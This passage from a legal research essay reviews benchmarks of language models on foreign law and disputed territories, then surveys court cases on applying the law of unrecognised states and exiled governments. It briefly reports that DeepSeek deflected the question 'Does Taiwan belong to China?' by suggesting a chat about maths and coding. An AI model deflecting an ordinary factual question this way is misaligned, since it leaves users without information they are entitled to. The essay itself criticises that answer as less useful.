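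Those models date from late 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the laws of China, California and Germany. They wrote scenarios that give no hint of a country and worked out the legal result in all three places. For example, suppose a 16-year-old buys an online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

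The benchmark has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues. Some ask for the result in one named place. Others ask the model to choose the option that gives the correct results for all three places. The hardest ask it to match each place to a conclusion from a pool.

| Model | One named place | All three in one option | Matching each place to its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
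| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

The last column matters most for contested law. Someone asking about a marriage in Hargeisa may need to know both Somaliland's rule and Somalia's, and an assistant that knows both can still attribute them to the wrong authorities. Judging by the scores, this is a real risk even for models that do almost perfectly when the question names a single place.

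The exact numbers may not be reliable. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three AI models had agreed on its answer and cited suitable sources, which probably removed many of the difficult questions and raised the scores on the easier tasks. One of those models was GPT-5.5, so it is odd that its successor, GPT-5.6, failed more than half of the matching questions. A model that mixed up two countries would normally still get the third right, but GPT-5.6 mostly got all three right or all three wrong, so part of its low score may come from the format of the task rather than from confusion about law.

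The models also cited sources poorly. When asked about one named place, GPT-5.6 was nearly always right, but it scored only 60 out of 100 for citing the right legal authorities. This makes its answers harder to check, and users in contested places have more reason than most to check them.

Accuracy also still differs between places. The strongest models did about equally well on all three legal systems when the question named one place, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 96.1% of the time on Chinese law, 85.7% on Californian law and 72.7% on German law. These are three of the best-documented legal systems in the world, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model knows the law of a small or unrecognised state.

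### Measuring answers about disputed territory

All of the studies so far covered places where nobody disputed which state's law was in force. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked models who owns a disputed territory. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the paper's method for measuring consistency is still useful.

The BorderLines dataset covers 251 disputed territories taken from a Wikipedia list. Each has a multiple-choice question, translated into the main language of every country that claims the territory. Including English versions as a control, the dataset has 726 questions in 49 languages.

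Their worked example is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco claims. The question is whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. The model answers "Spain" in Spanish, "Spain" in English and "Morocco" in Arabic. To measure consistency, the researchers compare every pair of answers, score a pair 100 if the two name the same country and 0 if they don't, and take the average:

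consistency = (sum of the scores for all pairs) ÷ (number of pairs)

The three answers about Ceuta form three pairs. The Spanish and English answers match, so that pair scores 100. The Arabic answer differs from both, so the other two pairs score 0. Ceuta's consistency score is the average of the three, 100 ÷ 3, or about 33.

A model can get a high score with wrong answers. If its answer were "Morocco" in all three languages, it would score 100, although Spain governs the city.

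GPT-4 named the country that controls a territory 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% of the time when asked in the languages of the other claimants, a relative difference of about 22%. Instructions that had no bearing on the facts changed this gap. It fell to about 10% when GPT-4 was told to begin its answers with "As a UN peacekeeper", and rose to about 34% when it had to begin with "As a citizen of" the country whose language was being used.

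When asked which country Crimea belongs to, GPT-4 gave different answers in Russian and Ukrainian. In Russian, it answered "Russia", which has occupied the peninsula since 2014, and noted that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian. It answered "Ukraine" in Ukrainian and called the annexation illegal. When told to respond as a UN peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both languages.

This test's question is poorly suited to legal purposes because it requires a single owner and does not distinguish control from legal title. "Russia" is a useful answer for someone registering a birth in Crimea, but not for someone who needs a Ukrainian official to accept the certificate. The instructions required GPT-4 always to pick one country, so it couldn't earn credit for explaining the difference.

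### Taiwan and other disputes since 2025

Newer studies cover fewer places in more depth, and Taiwan gets the most attention. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions in both English and traditional Chinese, including "Is Taiwan a country?", "Who governs Taiwan?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages. Claude Opus 4.5 passed ten in English and eight in Chinese. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none in either language.

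Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects a position in the dispute. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoid phrases such as "One China principle" and "province of China". An answer that accurately reported Beijing's position in Beijing's own words could fail on the wording alone. The scores therefore measure how closely models follow one side's account of Taiwan's status, not how fairly they describe the dispute.

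The effect of language is also weaker than Ko claims. Ko writes that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but only 12 scored differently in the two languages in the paper's results table, most by one or two questions out of ten. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant: it passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have trained models to promote Beijing's view to English speakers, but calls this speculative. MiniMax M2, another Chinese model, did slightly better in English than in Chinese.

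The developer's country seems to matter more for Taiwan than it did for legal questions that named no country. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), the average stances of American and Chinese models on Taiwan were 1.50 points apart, with the American average on the pro-American side of zero and the Chinese average on the other side. The gap was 1.08 points on the South China Sea and only 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar. Models from the two countries may therefore apply the same tax law to a question in English but disagree about whose law is in force in Taipei.

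Some models decline to discuss disputed territory. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), DeepSeek responded to the question "Does Taiwan belong to China?" by suggesting a chat about maths and coding instead. Another model described Taiwan's own government and military, Beijing's claim, and how other countries disagree over recognising Taiwan. The second answer would be more useful to someone with a practical question about property in Taipei.

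Developers' home countries also matter in disputes that don't involve the United States. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) covers Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. A Korean model strongly favoured Korea's position, while a Japanese model was divided between the Korean and Japanese positions. On the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, two American models took Japan's side, although they mostly aimed for neutrality. This doesn't show whether they were expressing a view about legal title or just reporting who administers the islands.

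### Swapping the countries and changing the user

Researchers can also change the countries in a scenario and see whether a model's legal analysis changes. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 61 scenarios about war crimes, aggression and other violations of international law. In one, Armenian forces recruit child soldiers from Azerbaijani communities, and the paired version reverses the two sides. Seven models that anyone can download classified the acts, rated their seriousness and argued each side's case. An AI judge scored how differently each model treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 15.

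Any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also used invented countries and peaceful pairs such as France and Germany for comparison. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension. Average scores were highest for China and Taiwan (5.33), Russia and Ukraine (5.24), and Israel and Palestine (4.85).

The direction of the bias was clear in some cases. When the models' analysis leaned one way, it favoured Ukraine over Russia 86% of the time, India over Pakistan 72% of the time and Kosovo over Serbia 69% of the time. For China and Taiwan, and for Israel and Palestine, the direction reversed when the researchers put the question to the judge differently, so the results don't show which side the models favour. The India and Pakistan scenarios don't test what models say about who owns Kashmir.

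Some differences in treatment may be defensible. One pair of scenarios describes Saudi forces bombing an apartment building and killing Yemeni civilians, then reverses the roles. When Yemen was the attacker, Qwen3.5-397B pointed out that "the armed forces of Yemen" could mean the Houthis, who control the capital, or troops loyal to the internationally recognised government. It didn't do so when Saudi Arabia was the attacker, and the judge counted this as unequal treatment. But a lawyer would want to know who commanded Yemen's forces if those forces dropped the bomb, and the question hardly arises when the Yemenis are the victims. A test that rewards identical answers can therefore penalise a model for pointing out that a government is contested.

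Abboud and colleagues also tested whether models favour the user's own country. They added a line such as "I'm a law student from [country]", naming either the attacking country or its target. The answers changed a good deal, but not reliably in favour of the user's country. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% of the pairs shifted towards the user's country and 7% to 23% shifted away from it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means every answer moved towards the user's country, each model's average shift was between 0.03 and 0.12. Only Qwen3.5-397B's shift was statistically significant.

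This is mildly reassuring for a user in Mogadishu or Hargeisa who mentions where they come from. It is consistent with the larger effect in BorderLines, where GPT-4 had to speak as a citizen of the country and the question was in that country's language. The nationality tests were all in English and concerned blame for invented atrocities, so they don't show whether a user's nationality changes what a model says about who governs a city.

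Nationality should change the answer to many legal questions because it is a connecting factor. The citizenship of the Tuvaluan parent's child, for example, depends partly on the parent's nationality. A useful test would separate changes that the law requires from changes that only please the user. None of these studies does that, because their scenarios involve international crimes, where the user's nationality is irrelevant.

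### Exile governments, Indigenous law and unrecognised states

None of the studies above tests models on the decrees of a government in exile, the law of an Indigenous people, or the everyday law of an unrecognised state, though such tests may exist elsewhere. The studies offer some hints about what those tests would find, but their designs hide the errors that matter most in such cases.

Somaliland could not appear as a claimant in BorderLines because it isn't in ISO 3166, the international list of country codes that the dataset uses to define countries. Western Sahara, which Morocco mostly controls and an independence movement claims, is not among the 32 pairs of countries in *Poli-Bias*. *Poli-Bias* does include Taiwan, Palestine and Kosovo, but it tests how models apply international criminal law to them, not local law, such as how a court in Kosovo would treat a lease.

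The studies of Crimea have the same gap. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) uses twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, half framed from Russia's side and half from Ukraine's. One bases Russia's claim to Crimea on historical ties, and its counterpart bases Ukraine's on internationally recognised borders. A model's responses show which claim it treats as more persuasive, but not whether it can tell someone in Sevastopol which registry holds the deed to their flat, or whether a court in Kyiv would accept a transfer recorded there.

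Wang and Suresh's method and the test for US bias in *WILDSEEK* can detect an answer from the wrong country, but not one that leaves out a legal order within the right country, such as Indigenous law. Wang and Suresh sorted answers by country or region. If the grandmother in the custody dispute got an answer based entirely on state law, with no mention of the tribe's court, it would count as "US", which is the correct country. It would also pass the *WILDSEEK* test, provided her question mentioned an American state.

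The Belarusian with the exile passport would probably name Belarus, so the model would have little need to guess a country from her language. The greater risk is that it describes the law of the government in Minsk as the only law there is, or treats the opposition's decree as binding on border guards. Neither the studies of missing countries nor those of disputed land cover cases where two bodies claim to govern the same undisputed state.

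In existing tests, models have sometimes changed which law they apply, or which country they say owns a territory, when the language of the question changed or they were told to give one answer, even though the facts stayed the same. Strong models can know several countries' rules and still attribute them to the wrong places. Models have also made more mistakes about law that is less widely documented, which probably includes most of the law in these cases. How large these errors are for Somaliland or a tribal court is unknown.

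To measure which law models assume, researchers would have to stop asking which single state a place belongs to. They could ask separately which office registers marriages in Hargeisa, which state most governments say the city belongs to, and whether a British official will accept the marriage certificate. The answers could be Somaliland's, Somalia, and "it depends on what the certificate is for", and a model could get any one of them right and the others wrong.

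## When do courts apply the law of a state their government does not recognise?

In *MM v NA* (2020), a couple who had married in Hargeisa asked the English High Court to declare that they were husband and wife. Britain did not recognise Somaliland, so it was unclear whether a wedding under Somaliland's law had any effect in England. Mrs Justice Roberts ruled that it did. Her judgment draws on about a century of cases in which courts had taken two approaches to the law of an unrecognised state.

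Under the first approach, the court refuses to apply the unrecognised state's law. It reasons that a state its own government doesn't recognise does not exist for the court and so cannot make law. A court in Bolzano, Italy, reasoned this way in 1971 about a divorce from East Germany, which Italy did not recognise. It gave the divorce no effect, then divorced the couple itself under Italian law because one spouse could not leave East Germany and their married life had ended.

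This approach keeps judges from contradicting their own government on foreign affairs. English lawyers call this the "one voice" principle, after Lord Atkin's 1939 remark that the state "cannot speak with two voices" about whom it recognises. But in a case like the car crash in Hargeisa, the approach leaves the court with only a legal fiction to apply.

Under the second approach, the court applies the law because people live under it. They marry, trade and inherit by the rules that local officials enforce, and a foreign judge who ignores those rules changes their legal position after they have acted. But by applying the law, the court risks giving some respectability to whoever seized the territory.

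### From Soviet decrees to East German typewriters

The English rule that courts refuse to apply the law of an unrecognised government comes from *Luther v Sagor*. The Soviet government had nationalised goods belonging to the Luther company and sold them to Sagor, and Luther claimed them back in England. At trial, the Foreign Office told the court that Britain had "never officially recognised the Soviet Government in any way". Mr Justice Roche therefore held that the Soviet nationalisation decree could not take away Luther's property.

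Before the case ended, the Foreign Office recognised the Soviets as the de facto government of Russia, and in 1921 the Court of Appeal decided for Sagor. As Underhill and Pender explain, recognition applies retroactively, so the appeal judges treated the old decree as if Britain had already recognised the government that issued it. The same people governed Russia at both hearings, but the ruling on who owned the goods changed because the Foreign Office had sent a different letter.

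The US Supreme Court had already faced a similar problem after the Civil War, when it had to decide which laws of the rebel states to uphold. In *Texas v White* (1869), it accepted laws "necessary to peace and good order among citizens", such as those on marriage, inheritance and the sale of property, and rejected laws that supported the rebellion. It rejected the Texan law in that case, which made certain bonds easier to transfer, on that ground. A few years later, the Court allowed companies that Georgia had created during the war to sue, because creating companies was ordinary legislation.

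New York's highest court decided a dispute much like Luther's in *Salimoff v Standard Oil* (1933). It let Standard Oil keep oil that the Soviet government had expropriated and sold to the company, although the United States still did not recognise that government. Judge Pound wrote that everyone knew Soviet Russia was a government, not "a band of robbers". The United States had refused to recognise it "as one might refuse to recognize an objectionable relative", he wrote, but it still existed.

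In *Law, Politics and the Legislation of the Unrecognized Government*, Merrills gives two reasons why the ruling was easier to reach than it looks. American firms had traded with the Soviet Union for years, and a decision against Standard Oil would have damaged that trade. The State Department had also told the court that it knew the Soviets controlled the territory and that it had "no disposition to ignore that fact".

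When the State Department took a different view, American judges followed it. After the Soviet Union invaded the Baltic states in 1940, it issued decrees claiming to nationalise ships belonging to their citizens. The State Department told the courts that it recognised neither the occupation nor the decrees, and the courts gave the decrees no effect. The courts also refused because the ships were outside the Baltic states, and American courts would not enforce even a recognised government's seizure of property abroad. Still, *Salimoff* gave judges less independence than Pound's language suggests.

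The Supreme Court of New York went further in *Upright v Mercury Business Machines Company* (1961). A company controlled by the East German state had sold typewriters to Mercury, a New York firm, and transferred its right to payment to Upright, an American. Mercury had the goods but argued that it need not pay, because the United States did not recognise East Germany. The appeal judges rejected that defence. East Germany itself still could not sue, but they held that an unrecognised government may have a "juridically cognizable" existence, meaning that a court can take account of it. To escape the debt, Mercury would have to show that the sale or the transfer of the claim had broken American law or a definite national policy.

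According to Merrills, *Upright* also suggests a change in who has to persuade the court. In a 1924 case, New York's judges expected the party relying on a Soviet decree to show why public policy favoured it. After *Upright*, the party resisting the foreign law had to show why public policy forbade it. This matters in practice to someone whose divorce or inheritance depends on such a law, because in most private disputes nobody can point to a national policy for or against applying it.

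### Carl Zeiss and the English exception

English judges reached a similar position more slowly. *Carl Zeiss Stiftung v Rayner & Keeler*, reported in 1967, depended on whether the Council of Gera, a local authority in East Germany, could validly act in the affairs of the Carl Zeiss foundation. The Foreign Secretary had certified that Britain did not recognise East Germany and that the Soviet Union remained the lawful sovereign there. The Court of Appeal had therefore given the council's acts no effect.

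The House of Lords reversed that decision. The Soviet Union had set up the East German government, so the judges treated East German laws as the work of a subordinate of the recognised sovereign. They could then give effect to the laws without contradicting the Foreign Office. Twenty years later the Court of Appeal used the same reasoning for Ciskei. It treated Ciskei's government as South Africa's delegate, although South Africa had set up the territory and declared it independent in order to say that it no longer governed there.

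The argument that an unrecognised state acts as an agent works only if there is a recognised state it could be acting for. Somaliland declared independence after Somalia's central government collapsed, and nobody could plausibly call it Somalia's agent.

For a place like that, an aside by Lord Wilberforce in *Carl Zeiss* has been more useful than the decision itself. He suggested that courts might accept the situation that actually existed in a territory where a case concerned "private rights, or acts of everyday occurrence, or perfunctory acts of administration", provided that justice and common sense favoured doing so and public policy permitted it. He left the point open because he did not need it to decide the case.

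Other judges repeated the idea, also in remarks that did not bind later courts. In a case about hotels in northern Cyprus, Lord Denning said he would accept laws from a body in effective control on people's "marriages, their divorces, their leases, their occupations, and so forth". In the Ciskei case, Lord Donaldson said that a court could treat a government as being without law, but that it was quite another thing to treat the inhabitants as outlaws who could not marry or buy goods on credit.

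Merrills objected in 1968 to a general refusal with a list of exceptions, which he thought would cause confusion. He preferred to apply the ordinary rules of conflict of laws to recognised and unrecognised governments alike. A court could still reject a particular law under the public policy exception. The two methods give the same answer for a wedding, but they could differ for a large commercial contract under Somaliland law, because under Lord Wilberforce's version someone must first argue that the contract counts as a private right or an everyday act.

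### The Namibia exception

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, dealt with the same difficulty in a 1971 advisory opinion. South Africa had governed Namibia under an international mandate and stayed after the mandate ended. The court held that its presence was illegal and that UN members therefore had to avoid economic and other dealings with South Africa that concerned Namibia.

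Taken strictly, that could have left Namibians without valid marriages or birth records. The American representative told the court that a foreign state would violate people's rights if it refused to accept that Namibians could marry under the laws in force, or treated their children as illegitimate. The Dutch representative argued that states could refuse to recognise South African rule and still take account of it where justice to an individual required this.

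In paragraph 125 of its opinion, the court said that South Africa's official acts for Namibia after the mandate ended were illegal and invalid. But it said this invalidity could not extend to acts, such as registering births, deaths and marriages, whose effects "can be ignored only to the detriment of the inhabitants". Lawyers call this the Namibia exception.

The three kinds of registration are examples, so whether the exception covers an act depends on whether ignoring that act would harm the inhabitants. The exception also does not change the ruler's legal status. A foreign registrar can accept a Namibian birth certificate from 1972 while holding that the officials who issued it had no right to be there.

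Later courts applied the idea well beyond registers. In *Cyprus v Turkey* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights considered the part of Cyprus that Turkey has controlled since invading in 1974. The judges wrote that "life goes on in the territory concerned for its inhabitants", and held that other states and international courts could not simply ignore what the local authorities, expressly including the courts, did to make that life tolerable.

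Hong Kong's highest court extended the principle to money in *Chen Li Hung v Ting Lei Miao* (2000). A Taiwanese court had appointed trustees to collect a bankrupt man's assets, some of which were in Hong Kong. China does not recognise the authorities in Taiwan, but the Hong Kong judges gave effect to the Taiwanese order. Mr Justice Bokhary set three conditions:

- the order concerns private rights
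- giving effect to it accords with justice, common sense and the needs of law and order
- doing so would not harm the sovereign's interests or otherwise offend public policy

Bokhary relied partly on Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who argued that a lawful ruler driven out by a usurper would rather people obeyed the usurper's ordinary laws for the time being than have law collapse altogether. Even the ousted government might therefore accept the exception, though nobody in such a case normally asks that government whether it does.

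### Divorces and flights in northern Cyprus

Only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus. Two English cases about it show how far the exception extends.

*Emin v Yeldag* (2002) concerned a British woman born in Cyprus whose marriage had been dissolved by a court in northern Cyprus. She wanted to bring a financial claim in England against her former husband. English law allows such a claim after a foreign divorce only if England recognises the divorce, so she needed the northern court's decree to be recognised. Two years earlier, another English judge had refused to recognise a northern Cypriot divorce, but without hearing the government's view. In *Emin*, the Attorney General supported recognition.

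Mr Justice Sumner recognised the divorce. He held that the exception for private and family rights was part of English law but must never conflict with the government's foreign policy. The Family Law Act 1986 covers countries that contain several territories with separate legal systems, so he could treat Cyprus as one country with two such territories and accept the northern decree without calling the north a state.

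In the other case, an airline and a tour operator challenged the British government's refusal to allow direct flights between Britain and northern Cyprus. The High Court rejected the challenge in 2009, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2010. In the High Court, Mr Justice Wyn Williams asked whether the northern authorities' acts regulated the day-to-day affairs of people in the territory, and whether they were "essentially private in character". He found that acts concerning international aviation met neither condition.

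Whether a court applies an unrecognised state's law seems to depend on which official act it must treat as valid, however much the outcome matters to ordinary people. In *Emin*, the court only had to accept that two people were no longer married. In the flights case, the claimants needed Britain to accept northern Cyprus's authority over international air traffic, a power that states exercise in their dealings with each other, even though many northern Cypriots would say that a direct flight to see family in London is a day-to-day affair.

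The exception is also weaker when the judge's own country claims the territory. Rhodesia was a British colony whose government declared independence in 1965, and Parliament responded with legislation reserving the power to make law there. In *Adams v Adams*, an English court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had not been lawfully appointed or taken the required oath, so the wife, who wanted to remarry, could not. Parliament later passed legislation to validate Rhodesian marriages and divorces, which suggests it found the result hard to defend.

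### Answering the couple from Hargeisa

The couple in *MM v NA* were in nearly the same position as the couple who ask an assistant whether their Somaliland certificate will count in Britain. The husband, a Dutch citizen from a Somali family, had lived in Britain since 2001, and the wife had grown up in Somaliland. They held a religious wedding in Hargeisa in March 2013. Ten days later the district court there confirmed the marriage and gave them a certificate.

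The couple were not in dispute with each other. They had offered to marry again at an English register office, but the registrar refused because they might already be married. The Attorney General appointed barristers to help the court with the law and instructed Guleid Jama, a lawyer in Hargeisa, as an expert.

Roberts divided the case into two questions and first asked whether the marriage was valid where it took place. The law of the place where the ceremony is held governs the form of a wedding, and the law of each person's domicile governs their capacity to marry.

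Jama explained that Somaliland has no separate family statute and that its courts apply Sharia law to marriage. Both spouses must consent, the bride's guardian must agree, and at least two witnesses must attend. The marriage takes effect on the date of the marriage contract. A court certificate is evidence of the marriage but is not required for it to take effect. Based on Jama's evidence, Roberts found the marriage valid under Somaliland law.

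She then asked whether England should recognise it. If Britain had recognised Somaliland, the answer would have followed from the first one. Because Britain did not, she had to decide whether the exception for private rights applied, and she gave four reasons for holding that it did:

1. Britain had only withheld recognition from Somaliland. It had never reserved the power to make law there, as it had for Rhodesia.
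2. English judges had supported an exception for private and family rights for more than fifty years, and *Emin* had applied it to a divorce. A court that can accept the end of a marriage can also accept its beginning.
3. Marriage is private in character and belongs to people's day-to-day affairs, unlike international aviation.
4. A refusal would have put England out of step with other legal systems, for no good reason.

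The head of the Foreign Office's East Africa department told the court that recognising a Somaliland marriage would not imply closer political relations with Somaliland, and that the office was unlikely to object. Roberts called this evidence "an important safety valve". She declared that the couple were validly married and that England recognised the marriage.

So an assistant can tell the couple that an English court has recognised a Somaliland marriage and that theirs will probably count in England and Wales too, if it met the local requirements and both were free to marry. The ruling does not bind courts in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The certificate is good evidence but may not be enough alone. The couple in *MM v NA* also had authentication from two Somaliland ministries and a sworn statement from the imam who married them.

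The couple are asking because one of them wants to join the other in Britain, and immigration officials apply their own tests. In 2015, five years before the judgment, the Home Office had let the wife in *MM v NA* enter as her husband's partner rather than as his spouse. Her visa therefore did not depend on the marriage, and winning recognition of a marriage does not guarantee a visa. The assistant should check the current immigration rules separately.

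It should also check whether Britain's position on Somaliland has changed. The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026), published in October, describes Somaliland as still seeking recognition and mentions only Israel as having granted it. Saxafi Media's *Somaliland* (2026), posted on 4 December, also discusses only Israel's recognition. As far as these reports show, Israel is still the only state that has recognised Somaliland.

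Israel's decision does not affect English courts, which go by the British government's view. If Britain recognised Somaliland, the couple would no longer need the exception. Because recognition is retroactive, it could also help people who married years ago.

### Driving licences and other papers

People from unrecognised states need foreign officials to accept many documents besides marriage certificates. Courts and legislatures have dealt with some of them.

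| Act or document | Authority behind it | Treatment abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Somaliland | England recognised it |
| Divorce | Northern Cyprus | England recognised it |
| Divorce | Rhodesia after 1965 | An English court refused; Parliament later validated such divorces |
| Bankruptcy order | Taiwan | Hong Kong gave effect to it |
| Company registration | Taiwan | Australian and British statutes let courts apply the local company law |
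| International air traffic | Northern Cyprus | England refused to accept the authority's acts |

The company statutes came about for commercial reasons. Underhill and Pender describe how, in the late 1980s, a steel company owned by Taiwan's government dropped plans for a multi-billion-dollar mill in Australia because its legal position there was uncertain. Australia's parliament then told courts to apply the company law actually followed in the place where a company was set up, whether or not Australia recognises that place as a state.

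None of the cases above was about a driving licence. Issuing one is close to Lord Wilberforce's "perfunctory acts of administration". In 1996 an English tax tribunal described the exception similarly, as covering "matters of routine administration such as the registration of births, marriages or deaths". A licence seems routine enough to qualify, but people use licences for two different purposes.

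Suppose an Australian court hears Underhill and Pender's hypothetical claim about a car crash in Hargeisa, and someone argues that the driver had no right to be on the road. The driver's Somaliland licence would be evidence of what the local rules allowed. Accepting it for that purpose would easily fit the exception, since the court would only be finding out what people could lawfully do in Hargeisa.

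If the same driver moves to Sydney and wants to drive on the Somaliland licence, the answer depends on local traffic law. Each country decides which foreign licences it accepts or exchanges, and it may require a new driving test for reasons unrelated to recognition. The Namibia exception does not give anyone a right to drive in another country, so an assistant should look up the licensing rules where the person wants to drive and should not infer from *MM v NA* that the licence is valid there.

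A similar distinction helps with other documents. A birth certificate can prove when and where a child was born and who the parents are, the kind of facts the Namibia opinion protects. Whether the child has a country's nationality depends on that country's law. A passport goes further, because its holder asks border officials to accept that the issuing authority can vouch for its citizens abroad.

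### Does applying the law reward the seizure?

Some lawyers object to the whole exception. If a government invades its neighbour and foreign courts then apply its laws, the invader gets part of what it wanted. An old maxim of international law, *ex injuria jus non oritur*, holds that no right can arise from a wrong. *Territorial Status Triggering a Functional Approach to Statehood* (2020) cites the maxim among the considerations that complicate the status of territories operating as states in practice, though the article favours treating them as states for particular purposes.

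F. A. Mann, a leading authority on international law in the English courts, made the most careful argument against applying an unrecognised state's laws. He wrote that non-recognition means a state's acts have no international effect for now, and that marriages and divorces can be validated retrospectively if recognition comes. He argued that the lawful sovereign could reasonably take offence if a foreign court gave a usurper's laws partial effect. English judges had refused to accept such laws in Rhodesia, which Britain claimed, so in his view they could hardly ask other sovereigns to tolerate more than Britain would. Mann thought that hardship to individuals would be rare and temporary.

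That last prediction has not held up well. Somaliland and northern Cyprus have both gone without general recognition for decades. A couple who married in Hargeisa in 1991 could still be waiting for the recognition that would validate their marriage.

Sumner rejected Mann's argument in *Emin* because the weight of English, American and European authority was by then against it. The Rhodesian precedent also looks weaker in hindsight, because Parliament itself stepped in to save the divorces. Grotius answered the concern about giving offence by saying that a sensible sovereign would prefer legally effective marriages to chaos in territory it hopes to recover. But this assumes what sovereigns want. In *MM v NA*, the evidence on foreign policy came from the British Foreign Office, and the judgment records none from the government of Somalia.

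The stronger reply is that refusing to apply the law mainly harms private people rather than the unrecognised government. If England had declared the Hargeisa marriage void, the authorities in Hargeisa would barely have noticed, but a hospital worker and his wife would have lost their married status. Roberts pointed out that the couple could then have married at a register office, but that remedy is not available to people whose spouse has died or whose former spouse will not cooperate.

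The limits on the exception also answer part of the objection. *Texas v White* excluded laws that furthered the rebellion or defeated citizens' just rights, and the Hong Kong test excludes orders that would harm the sovereign's interests. Cases about seized land are harder, because ownership is a private right but the seizure may be the wrong that led other states to withhold recognition.

The principle can have uncomfortable results, as an Australian case from the Second World War shows. A bank incorporated in Czechoslovakia sued a debtor in the state of Victoria, who argued that the German occupiers had dissolved the bank by decree. The trial judge disregarded German control because Australia had not recognised it. In 1943 the appeal judges reversed that decision, holding that Germany plainly controlled Czechoslovakia and that this mattered for private rights, whatever "the interests, merits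 or demerits of the occupying power". On that reasoning, a debtor might use a Nazi decree to avoid paying the bank. A court today could perhaps refuse to apply such a decree because of its content, but the occupier's control alone is not a reason to refuse.

Underhill and Pender approve of the appeal judges' method and, more broadly, would let courts establish for themselves which authority is in control when a case concerns private rights. Governments grant or withhold recognition for political reasons. Australia, for example, did not recognise the People's Republic of China until 1972, long after it was obvious who governed the country. A judge's task is to resolve a dispute fairly between two people, who will usually have acted on the law as they found it. Deferring to the government makes more sense when an unrecognised state itself wants to sue or claims immunity, and disputes between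 rival governments of one state raise separate problems.

*MM v NA* does not go this far. Roberts reached her conclusion after the Foreign Office had indicated that it was unlikely to object, and in *Emin* the Attorney General had supported recognition, so neither judge had to decide whether to give effect to an ordinary marriage against the government's wishes. Both described the exception as subject to foreign policy, so an English court might well give way if the government objected, and the couple would then be unmarried in England for diplomatic reasons. Judges may also find control harder to assess than Underhill and Pender allow. It was easy to assess in Hargeisa, but would be much harder in a town that had changed hands twice in a year.

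Cyprus has to answer these questions about foreign territories while its own government does not control the north of the island. Hatzimihail (2023), in *Private International Law Matters involving Non-Recognized States*, finds that the situation in the north influences how Cyprus treats private-law matters from unrecognised territories in the former Soviet Union. A court in Nicosia that accepted a marriage from Abkhazia, a breakaway part of Georgia, would know that someone might cite its reasoning to support the authorities in the north. English judges can more easily treat the exception as a minor, humane adjustment to the law.

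*From Statehood to Effectiveness* (Gruenbaum, 2022) examines the main approaches courts take to unrecognised states' law and the reasons for applying it. As its title suggests, it shifts attention from whether the lawmaker is a state to whether the law is effective. This helps in private disputes because experts like Jama can testify about which rules people follow in Hargeisa and which court enforces them, while no evidence could settle whether Somaliland is a state to the satisfaction of both the British and Israeli governments.

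Gruenbaum also concludes that if courts can apply rules without first establishing that a state made them, conflict of laws may be able to deal with rules that never came from a state. That would go much further than the English cases have. Somaliland has courts, ministries and a parliament, and its law resembles a state's in everything but recognition. Somali customary law, which Jama also described to the court, is unwritten. Elders decide disputes under it and remember their earlier decisions. Roberts could leave customary law aside because Sharia law governed the marriage.

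## Can a government or state without territory still make binding law?

A court in Hargeisa enforces Somaliland's marriage law, but a government in exile has no courts or police in the country it claims to govern. Judges in London and New York have still enforced the decrees of governments that had fled. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that a state may survive even if it loses its land to the sea.

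Exile and land loss raise different questions. When a government goes into exile, someone else runs its country, so people argue over who may act for the state. If Tuvalu's islands became uninhabitable, no rival would be running them. The questions would be whether Tuvalu was still a state and what effect its laws could have for citizens who all lived under another country's law. Courts have decided many disputes over exiled governments, but none has yet dealt with a state that has lost all its land.

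### Ships, bonds and gold

Germany invaded Norway in April 1940. On 18 May the Norwegian government, by then in the far north of the country, issued a decree taking ownership of the Norwegian merchant fleet and of the shipowners' claims outside occupied territory, to keep both from the Germans. It appointed a curator, Øivind Lorentzen, to exercise its new rights. About three weeks later the government left for Britain.

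In *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942), Lorentzen sued Lydden, a London firm, for breaking an agreement to charter a Norwegian ship. Lydden replied that any debt was located in England, where a Norwegian decree could not transfer it. Mr Justice Atkinson found for Lorentzen. He reasoned that the decree was not confiscatory, that Britain and Norway were allies in "a desperate war for their existence", and that comity, the respect courts show for other states' acts, also supported giving effect to the decree.

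The Dutch government issued its decree of 24 May 1940 from exile in England. Queen Wilhelmina and her ministers had moved there on 13 May, according to Goddard, the trial judge in *State of the Netherlands v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*. Under the decree, the government took title to certain property of people living in the Netherlands, in order to protect it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Netherlands Royal Decree of May 24, 1940, and Power of Attorney* (1940), a circular of 2 July, informed American banks of the decree and enclosed a translation and a letter about it from the US Secretary of State.

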